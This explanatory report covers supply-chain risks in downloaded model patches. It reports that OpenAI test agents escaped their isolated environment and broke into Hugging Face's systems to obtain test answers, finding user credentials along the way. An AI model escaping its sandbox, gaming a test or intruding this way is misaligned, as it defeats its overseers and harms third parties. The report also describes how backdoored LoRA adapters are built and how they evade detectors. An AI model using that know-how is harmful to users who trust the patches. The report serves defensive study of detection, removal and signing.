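AI agents make it easier to keep trying in this way. In November 2026 the security company JFrog reported on malicious models that it believed an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the first of them, a fake Llama model that combined three methods of attack: a configuration that pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files and a chat template. It was designed to steal passwords and access keys from the server that loaded it and send them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, where the upload would look like normal use of the hub.

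Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. JFrog could then identify the agent as ARTEX, an attack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but could not tell who was directing it. Five hours later the account had a new name and a second malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The default settings of current loading software would have blocked the pickle files and the template, and would have blocked the Python code unless the user had allowed it to run.

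### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

All these attackers used ordinary accounts on the hub. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems, which raised the more serious possibility that someone could change a trusted maker's files without the maker's involvement.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The models were the public GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

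What the public knew about the damage changed over several weeks:

- On 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that the agents might be its own, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small web apps that users host on the hub). It had checked its published software packages and found them clean. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data.
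- On 27 July the company answered that question in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces, says that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, along with some records of search queries.
- A later technical report by OpenAI gave the full extent. The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also modified a private source repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed without reaching any released software.

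These accounts contain no evidence that a user received an altered model. They come from the two companies involved, although OpenAI had outside security advisers check its main findings. Anyone who recorded a model's digest before the intrusion can check part of this independently by computing the digest of a fresh download and seeing whether the file has changed.

The agents were looking for test answers, not trying to spread malware. But one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the hub and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face. An intruder with other aims might have found more use for these credentials. An attacker who has one may not need to break into the hub, because they can use it to replace a patch under its real maker's name. A user who checks only the account name will see nothing wrong.

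### Two earlier warnings

Researchers had already found other ways to get a malicious file to users under a trusted name. To make models safer, Hugging Face offers a service that converts pickle files to safetensors. In 2024 security researchers showed that a malicious pickle could take over the service during conversion and then propose changes to other people's repositories in the service's name. An attacker could have used this to tamper with the models in those repositories.

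In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that after someone deleted their model hub account, another person could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that fetched the original model by name would then download the new one. The researchers used this method to run their own code on cloud services from Google and Microsoft. A program that requested an exact version of the original model would have received an error instead, because the new repository would not contain that version.

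Both were demonstrations, and neither is known to have harmed users. They matter for safety patches because old models are the most likely to need repair and to have makers who no longer maintain them.

### What hub scanning catches and misses

Hugging Face runs antivirus software on uploads, looks for dangerous commands in pickle files, and displays results from scanners made by JFrog and Protect AI. HiddenLayer found that Hugging Face had also sent files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. According to Cornelißen, the antivirus scan covers only files under 2 GB, so it would cover the company's 40 MB adapter but not a retrained model in a single 13 GB file.

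Scanners are good at detecting known malware and known dangerous formats. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an early JFrog search that flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face, 95% of them made with PyTorch. About a fifth tried to open a connection that would let an attacker control the computer. Some uploaders may have been security researchers running experiments, so there were probably fewer real attacks.

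Scanners have performed poorly against the attacks of 2026, even when the attacker used a format they were designed for. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) describes a supposed language model, found in March, that consisted of a single 10.2 KB pickle file. Real weights would be at least several hundred megabytes. The file gave an attacker remote control of any computer that opened it, and users had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

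| Attack | What carried it | What the hub's scanners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | A pickle file | "No issue", or still in the queue |
| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Python code | No threat |
| Second agent-built model, November 2026 | Python code, with no weights | No warning |
| Mir2k models, November 2026 | A program after the weights and a chat template | No alert |

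Scanners missed these attacks for different reasons. According to Antipov, those that missed the autumn campaign checked for known malware and risky file types but did not detect what the Python code would do. Detecting this is hard because many legitimate loaders also download files and start programs. The agent's second model had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine. Mir2k compressed the trojan in one of its models, which removed the patterns that antivirus software detects. In the other, it added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it.

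Outside researchers were the first to notice most of these attacks, and Hugging Face then removed the files, sometimes within hours. A new upload is therefore riskier than one that has been public for months, though someone can still add a new file to an old repository, as happened with the Mir2k models.

Attackers also use hubs in ways that a scan of model files would not detect. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Spaces that advertised fake cheats for computer games, at least one of which installed a password stealer. Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) describes how the operator of a malicious software package used Hugging Face in April 2026 to distribute malware and store stolen data.

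If the unknown account's adapter passes every scan, the company can be somewhat more confident that opening it will not infect a computer. The scans do not test how the patched assistant answers questions about medicines. They would also miss a backdoor in the adapter's weights, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers and contains no code.

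## Can a patch hide harmful behaviour in its weights, and can inspection find it?

A patch can hide harmful behaviour in its weights. Researchers have built adapters that score about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests but do what an attacker wants in most conversations that contain a trigger. Inspection catches many of these backdoors, especially when the inspector has seen similar ones before. But one detector that scored 98% or more in its makers' main tests found none of the adapters made with a newer method. A user with a trustworthy copy of the base model needs to examine only the patch.

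### How a backdoored adapter passes its tests

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two behaviours. If x is the prompt and y the answer, then

p(y | x) = p_attacker(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise.

A test without the trigger measures only the normal behaviour.

Such a backdoor takes little effort to make. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) considers a user who downloads an adapter for a stated task and can run and inspect it, but has no reliable information about its maker or training data. The adapter in the experiment was a safety tool that made a small Qwen model sort messages into harmless ones and attempts to hijack an AI system. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was a hijacking attempt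 that began with a reference to a particular internet standard and was labelled "harmless".

The finished adapter labelled all 60 hijacking attempts in the test set as harmless when they began with that reference. Without the reference, its accuracy was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, but 20 produced a backdoor that worked 73% of the time on average. A larger base model gave no protection. On a Qwen model with seven billion weights, 15 examples produced a backdoor that worked 96% of the time.

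An attacker can also add a backdoor to an adapter that people already want. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this to a coding adapter and a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B. The attack later became known as LoRATK. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when someone asked about OpenAI. The name appeared in 85% of such answers with the coding adapter and 92.5% with the maths adapter, compared with none before. The backdoored coding adapter scored 0.194 on a programming test, compared with 0.198 for the clean adapter and 0.174 for the model without an adapter, so users would still have found it helpful.

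Liu and colleagues had the training data for both adapters. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has only the weights, configuration and documentation shown on the hub. They generated substitute training data with another language model and used it to train a heavily poisoned adapter. They then merged this with the original adapter, giving the original more weight in the parts that mattered most for its task. The resulting backdoors worked more often than those made by adding a poisoned adapter to a clean one without this weighting, which worked only 21% to 64% of the time.

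| Published adapter | What the backdoor does | Task score, clean → backdoored | Attack success rate | Backdoor behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | Labels harmful text as safe | 0.931 → 0.954 | 82% | 7% |
| Chatbot | Describes a politician negatively | 0.830 → 0.816 | 78% | 35% |
| Personal-data masker | Leaks personal data | 0.957 → 0.963 | 77% | 18% |
| Medical adviser | Recommends a brand of medicine | 0.649 → 0.643 | 67% | 34% |

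The last column shows a weakness in the attack. The medical adviser was meant to recommend the brand only when a conversation mentioned basketball players, but it also did so in a third of the tests that didn't mention them. If those tests resemble real use, an attentive user would soon wonder about the brand, although the task scores alone don't reveal the problem.

Adapters for image models can also carry backdoors, although their small size makes this harder. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an adapter that draws a car for "car" but a cat for "cool car". The model represents the two prompts in nearly the same way, which makes them hard to separate with a low-rank change. Ordinary training on poisoned examples succeeded only about 5% of the time. Their method, MasqLoRA, first trains the adapter to treat the trigger as another word for the attacker's target.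 It succeeded 99.8% of the time on one Stable Diffusion model and 99.6% on another, and images for normal prompts matched their descriptions nearly as well as with a clean adapter.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that those that edit weights directly lost much of their effect on recent models. They also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

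### Why a safety patch is easier to disguise

If a maths adapter changes how a model handles harmful requests, something is wrong, but a safety patch is supposed to change this. A user who compares the patched model with the original will therefore find many changed refusals and cannot immediately tell whether any of them come from a backdoor.

The legitimate and malicious changes may even affect the same part of the model's processing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt resemble that of a harmless one, so the model answers the harmful prompt. Han and Takahashi's patch strengthens the internal signal that a request is harmful. An inspector who finds that a patch acts on this signal learns only that the patch concerns safety, which was already clear from its description.

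The safety judge in the table shows how well this disguise can work. The clean version mislabelled 4.7% of harmful texts as safe, and the backdoored version mislabelled 6.8% without the trigger. The difference is easy to miss because a clean safety judge makes the same kind of error. The clean versions of the other three adapters never showed the backdoor's behaviour, so any sign of it would have been suspicious. The backdoored judge also had the higher task score, so a user choosing by benchmark would have preferred it.

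This is still indirect evidence about safety patches. The two safety tools, Chen and colleagues' safety judge and Lelle's adapter, only classify text, whereas the company wants an assistant that refuses dangerous medical requests. There is no obvious reason the same approach would fail for such an assistant, but neither study tried it.

A safety patch should make the model refuse more harmful requests, so the company can look for requests that the original model refused but the patched model answers. A patch with no hidden harmful behaviour should produce few of these. The comparison will miss a backdoor with a precise trigger but may expose a carelessly made one.

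### What a trusted base model gives the defender

If the company has checked that its base model is the developer's own, any tampering by the unknown account must be in the 40 MB file. With a fully retrained copy, the company would have to examine the changes across all the weights. The patch loses this advantage if the base model is already a stranger's modified version, because comparing the model with and without the patch would not reveal a backdoor in the base.

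A LoRA adapter also has a simple structure. Linear algebra lets a user split the change it makes to each matrix into r pieces, where r is the rank:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one input pattern, v, and adds one output pattern, u, with strength σ. The list of strengths is called the spectrum. For example, a rank-1 change to a 2 × 2 matrix might have 1.2 and 1.6 in the top row and zeros below. Its input pattern is (0.6, 0.8), its output pattern is (1, 0) and its strength is 2. The input (0.6, 0.8) therefore adds (2, 0) to the output, while the input (0.8, −0.6) leaves it unchanged.

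If the company's file is a rank-8 adapter covering seven matrices in each of 32 layers, it has 1,792 rank-one pieces. A computer can examine all of them, but it is hard to know what a suspicious piece looks like.

Lelle tested whether a backdoor appears as one unusually strong piece, using 30 poisoned and four clean adapters. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Measures of whether a few pieces dominated the spectrum had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, so they were almost useless for detecting backdoors.

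For the same adapters, Lelle also measured how much the overall size of the change varied across the model's 196 adapted matrices. Every poisoned adapter showed more variation than every clean one, so this measure separated the two groups perfectly (AUC of 1). The calculation took less than a second and did not require running the model.

The result did not carry over to other models. On the Qwen model with seven billion weights, the AUC of the same measure fell to 0.65. The best of the 19 measures reached 0.70 and found nine of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any clean ones. The random numbers that training starts from affected the weights more than the poison did. On a small Llama model, the average size of the changes separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, but the variation was again close to useless. Even on the original Qwen model, the threshold that worked for rank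 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

A user would therefore have to train several clean adapters for the same task, base model and rank to know what a normal one looks like. Someone who can do that may not need the stranger's patch. Four clean adapters are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 25%, all four would pass inspection about a third of the time.

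### Detectors trained on other adapters

A researcher can also train a neural network to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones, instead of choosing one measurement. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) made 13,300 adapters for this purpose in *PEFTGuard*. Their detector stacks an adapter's changes from all layers into one block of numbers, like the colour channels of an image, and classifies it without running the language model.

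The detector was 98.3% to 100% accurate on Llama-2-7B adapters from attacks it had trained on, whose triggers ranged from a rare word to a biblical writing style. When it was trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, using news-sorting adapters, its accuracy was below 65% in 11 of 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Training on three kinds raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector, though 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test.

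Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who can train a copy of the detector and then adjust a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy accepts it. In one version, 34% of the adapters got past the real detector, and their backdoors still worked 94% of the time. Stronger adjustments got every adapter past it but cut the average attack success rate to about 46%. The researchers conclude that an attacker must give up a good deal to evade the detector.

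That conclusion seems too reassuring, because an attacker can test each adapter before uploading it and publish one whose backdoor still works. In the stronger test, the adapters kept 96.9% accuracy on their normal task, and the backdoors' success rates varied so widely around the average that most must have worked either nearly always or hardly ever.

Chen and colleagues tested their merged adapters with the detector and with LLMScan, which runs the model and measures how strongly its different parts influence the answers.

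| Backdoored adapter | Found by PEFTGuard | Found by LLMScan | LLMScan's false alarms on clean adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | 0% | 72% | 7% |
| Chatbot | 0% | 22% | 4% |
| Personal-data masker | 0% | 89% | 14% |
| Medical adviser | 0% | 25% | 1% |

PEFTGuard also accepted every clean adapter, so it raised no false alarms but gave no information. This is consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues, who report 98% to 100% accuracy but find that it falls when the attack is unfamiliar. LLMScan did better, but mainly on the two adapters triggered by a fixed sentence. It found few of those triggered by a topic.

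If backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's warnings can be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters on a hub have a backdoor, and a scanner performs as LLMScan did on the safety judge. It would flag seven of the 10 and about 700 clean ones, so only about one warning in 100 would be correct. A hub could not remove files on that basis. The company, which has only one adapter to consider, might still treat a warning as a reason to choose a different one.

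### Reading what a patch changed

Another approach is to measure how a patch changes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference across all the texts and translated the result into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

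The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask the two models five questions. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked when the only model available for comparison was a version from before chat training.

These models were trained for a single narrow purpose, and the traces faded when the training data was more varied. Adding even one part of unrelated text to ten parts of training data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the mark for naming the broad topic.

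A backdoor in a safety patch would probably be hard to detect with this method. Most of the patch's training examples would concern refusals, and only a few per cent would contain the trigger. The web texts would be unlikely to contain the trigger. The method would therefore probably produce a list of words about safety and refusal, which would match the patch's description.

A user could also apply Goel and colleagues' adapter, which makes a model describe its own changes, to a suspect patch. Weight changes add up, so the user can load the two in either order, and one such adapter can be used with many patches for the same base model. But the model that answers also contains the suspect patch, so a malicious maker could try to train the patch to make the model describe it as harmless.

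Activations can also reveal a backdoor while it is operating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detect from a model's activations when a backdoor is about to act. In controlled tests their AUC was above 0.99, including for classifiers built without using the trigger. The company could run such a classifier alongside its assistant, although an attacker who knows how it works might train a backdoor to avoid it.

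### Reconstructing the trigger

If an inspector can find the trigger, there is little left to argue about, because anyone can type it and watch the model misbehave. Guessing is rarely practical, but backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner around this weakness:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
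2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs: the model largely ignores the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its usual ones.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In a small Gemma model, a single token picked at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time on average. Other models differed in how much of the trigger was needed to activate the backdoor, with no clear link to model size.

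According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. But they apply mainly to fixed phrases, and the scanner has no formal guarantee.

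Topics are harder to recover than phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor reacts to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The study then compared activations across models and ranked the texts by how unusual they were. The related text came second, between two strings of meaningless numbers, and would have given an inspector a clue but not a working trigger.

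Some backdoors are not triggered by a single message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning the model activated the backdoor. A company could inspect a patched assistant, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the assistant on its own customer records.

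Lelle tried the simpler method of putting 21 plausible phrases in front of test messages and checking whether any changed the labels. It succeeded because phrases similar to the exact trigger also activated the backdoor. With 50 poisoned examples, other references to the same series of internet standards activated it 96% of the time, but similar references to other organisations' standards did so only 17% of the time. When the list included any reference from the trigger's series, the method found all 30 poisoned adapters. Without one, it found 25 or 26, depending on the statistic used, and the adapters it missed had weak backdoors. It flagged none of the four clean adapters in either case.

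The thresholds from the small Qwen model also worked on the larger Qwen and the small Llama, whereas the weight measurements did not carry over. The part of the trigger that the model learned varied, however. The Llama model reacted to the ordinary word "per" at the start of the phrase, so almost any message beginning with "per" set off the backdoor. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, no other type of phrase on the list activated the backdoor, and the better of the two statistics for detecting narrow backdoors failed completely when the trigger itself was left out.

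The method also suits Lelle's adapter better than the company's. A classifier with two labels can go wrong in only two ways, so a tester knows what to look for. A chat assistant with a backdoor might recommend a product, reveal a customer's address or give one dangerous answer about a particular medicine, so a tester would have to find the trigger by chance and then recognise the change.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

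A user could also treat every downloaded patch as suspect and try to weaken any backdoor in it. Sun and colleagues tried this on an adapter that classified film reviews. Its backdoor worked every time and its accuracy was 96.9%.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Blending in the original model's weights, then retraining on clean examples | 7.2% | 96.1% |
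| Retraining on clean examples | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0% | 64.6% |

Blending looks best here, but it may work less well for a safety patch. The fault is in the original model's weights, so mixing them back in could undo part of the repair. Someone with enough clean safety examples to retrain the patch could perhaps have made their own.

Liu and colleagues removed the part of their maths adapter that acts on the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The share of answers mentioning Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35%, while the maths score stayed about the same. The removal took almost no effort, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded. An attacker who expected this step could try to place the backdoor elsewhere.

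Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and training on adversarial prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detection might fail because today's tools are poor, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that detecting a backdoor is practically impossible for some models. They gave two constructions, each of which hides the backdoor from a different kind of inspector.

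One construction uses digital signatures and applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether fine details of the input contain a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An inspector who can send inputs to both versions but cannot look inside them cannot practically find even one input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist.

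A trusted base model doesn't help against this construction if the inspector can only compare its answers with the patched model's. But the company can also inspect its adapter's weights. In an ordinary network, the signature check would be visible as extra components, even if nobody could find an input that passes it. A LoRA adapter cannot add new components, so the attacker would have to build the check from low-rank changes to existing layers. The theorem doesn't establish whether this is possible with a patch of 20 million numbers.

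The other construction defeats an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of classifier that multiplies its input by a matrix of random numbers, takes cosines of the results and trains only the final step. An honest maker draws the random numbers independently, but the attacker draws them so that a small shift of the input in one secret direction reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the decision. No efficient inspection can tell the two sets of numbers apart if, as the proof assumes, there is no efficient solution to Continuous Learning With Errors, which amounts to spotting a faint hidden pattern in high-dimensional random data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of shallow random network, assuming that a different problem is hard to solve.

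Several of these conditions do not hold for a small patch on a known base:

- The attacker in the theorem chooses all of the network's random numbers. A patch maker chooses only those in the patch, and the company already has the rest from the developer.
- The random matrix in the theorem stays fixed after the attacker draws it. LoRA training normally adjusts both of an adapter's matrices.
- The secret shift passes through a cosine, which is what reverses the signs. An adapter's two matrices only multiply and add, so the same trick does not carry over directly.
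- The attacker can change the input by tiny numerical amounts. Customers of a chat assistant type words.

If the hardness assumption is right, the theorem shows that no efficient scanner can work for every kind of model, even with full access to the weights. It doesn't show that the company's adapter could contain an undetectable backdoor. Whether a reliable scanner is possible for small adapters on a known base is still an open question.

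However, LoRA adapters share one ingredient of the attack, because one of an adapter's two matrices usually starts as random numbers that the maker chooses. In the theorem, the attacker follows the published training method and tampers only with its random numbers, so a record of the training data and method would look normal. To rule out this kind of tampering, a maker would have to take the random numbers from a source they cannot influence and let others check that the training started from them.

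## What does a signature on a model file prove?

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or login account approved exactly these files. This is useful for a safety patch because inspection cannot rule out a backdoor, so the user has to rely partly on the maker. But a signature helps only if the user already knows which signer to expect, and hardly anyone on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, signs their work. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found valid signatures on about one in 6,800 of the Hugging Face changes it examined for 2023, which seems to be the most recent hub-wide count.

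### Signing three files together

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature covers all of a model's files.

Suppose a university group, Medsafe Lab, makes a patch for the company's customer-service assistant. The patch is a LoRA adapter with three files. The digests below are invented and shortened.

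| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors | The 20 million numbers | 9b41… |
| adapter_config.json | Settings for the loading tool | 5e07… |
| README.md | The model card, which describes the patch | c3d8… |

The lab signs the patch in four steps:

1. The signing program computes the digest of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
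3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file called model.sig. The three original files stay as they were.

The company downloads all four files and runs a checking program. The program first checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the signer the company named. It then recomputes the three digests from the files on the company's disk and compares them with those in the manifest.

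The signature has to cover the configuration file as well as the weights, because this file contains a number that scales the adapter's effect. An attacker who sets the number to zero switches the patch off without touching the weights. The configuration file's digest then no longer matches 5e07…, and the check fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates a similar case with a signed IBM model, where the program reports "Signature mismatch" after the configuration file is deleted.

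If Medsafe Lab had signed only the weights, the altered configuration would have passed the check, because the manifest would have had no entry for it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only some of the files and leave out templates and metadata. The attack in that paper exploited these unsigned files, and the paper concludes that signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

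An attacker could also add a fourth file, such as a chat template. This should make the check fail too, because the signing program's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes any difference between the two lists as a loss of integrity. However, the program skips Git's own housekeeping files.

Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could then combine signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights with an old configuration.

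The manifest does not cover the base model. An adapter's configuration usually names the base model, but many different files can have that name, so the company has to check the base model separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists servers that combine models, adapters and prompt templates as they run among the cases that ordinary software signing does not handle well.

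### Signing with a login instead of a lasting key

The maker in the RSA example had to keep the number 7 secret for as long as anyone relied on its signatures. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, replaces this long-term secret with a login. The steps below are drawn from Meiklejohn and colleagues and from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

1. Someone at Medsafe Lab starts the signing program, which opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the login, that provider issues a token confirming which account it was.
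2. The program creates a new pair of keys.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate, which is a signed statement that this public key belongs to release@medsafe-lab.example. The certificate typically expires after 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is there.
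6. The program saves all of this in model.sig. Nobody needs the private key again.

The company can still check the patch a year later, after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the lab signed it during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones unnoticed. Rekor arranges its entries in a structure called a Merkle tree. Take a log with four entries whose digests are a, b, c and d, and let H be the function that computes a digest:

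left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d), root = H(left, right)

To prove that c is in the log, Rekor supplies d and left. The company computes H(c, d), combines the result with left, and checks that it gets the published root. Changing any entry would change the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only about 20 digests for a million entries.

The log makes signatures public, including any that an attacker makes in the lab's name, but it cannot stop the attacker from signing. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the idea to the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. Browser makers and others responded with public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. In the same way, if someone takes over the lab's login and signs a malicious patch, the lab can find an unexpected entry under its name.

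Somebody has to watch the log, though, and Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for their own identity. A group that stopped maintaining its patch two years ago probably won't, and the malicious patch would pass the company's check.

OMS also accepts signatures made with traditional keys and certificates:

| Method | What the maker has to protect | What the user needs in advance | Entry in a public log |
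|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | A private key, often for years | The maker's public key | No |
| Company certificate | A private key, often for years | The certificate of the company or of the authority behind it | No |
| Sigstore | A login account | The account's name and the login provider | Yes |

A thief who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious files until the maker notices and revokes the key. A stolen Sigstore key is useless once its certificate expires, so the thief would try to steal access to the login account instead.

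The chip maker NVIDIA uses a company certificate for the models in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from an NGC web address and give it to the checking program. The models come from the same service, so an attacker who controlled it could replace both the model and the certificate, just as an attacker could replace both a file and a digest published beside it. A user who had saved the certificate before the attack would notice the change.

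### Who should have signed it?

No program can work out who ought to have signed a file. To check a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the expected account and login provider, for which, according to the documentation, "there are no sensible defaults". If the user copies the name from model.sig, the check will succeed for any properly signed file, including an attacker's.

Suppose an attacker registers the web domain medsafe-labs.example, with an extra "s", and opens a hub account with a matching name. They copy the real lab's description, upload a malicious adapter and sign it through Sigstore as release@medsafe-labs.example. The attacker controls that address, so Fulcio issues a genuine certificate and the signature is valid.

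The result of the check depends on where the company gets the signer's name. The check succeeds if the company copies the name from the attacker's page, but fails if it copies the name from the lab's website or from the research paper about the patch.

The fake Privacy Filter could have carried a valid signature too, because the Open-OSS account could have signed it under its own name. A signature check would have protected only users who knew which identity OpenAI signs with and rejected any other.

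The company has nowhere else to look up who should have signed the unknown account's 40 MB fix. A signature would still let the company check whether a later version comes from the same signer, which matters if the first version has worked well for a year.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published *Signing ML Artifacts* in 2025. The paper advises organisations to write a policy listing whose signatures they accept, check each signer against it, and only then check the files. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files.

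### How much of what people download has a signature

The tools are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing program on 4 April 2025. Version 1.1.1 followed in October, and its package listing still described the project as "Alpha".

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue and marked each with a "Signed" badge. One of them is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature on that copy proves that NVIDIA published the files, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA took them from Meta unaltered.

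Hugging Face lets makers sign their changes with GPG, an older system based on long-lived keys. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, the hub checks each signature against the key in the maker's profile and shows a "Verified" badge if it is valid. As Schorlemmer and colleagues note, a GPG signature covers one change to a repository, so a repository can contain both signed and unsigned changes. Users also can't fully repeat the check themselves, because Hugging Face does not publish makers' keys. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a staff member said that the company had discussed publishing them but had no date. Users therefore have to trust the hub's badge, which does not protect them if an intruder controls the hub.

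Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three software registries:

| Registry | Share signed in 2023 | Share of those signatures that were valid | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% | Signing required |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a built-in tool |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 |
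| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% | Optional |

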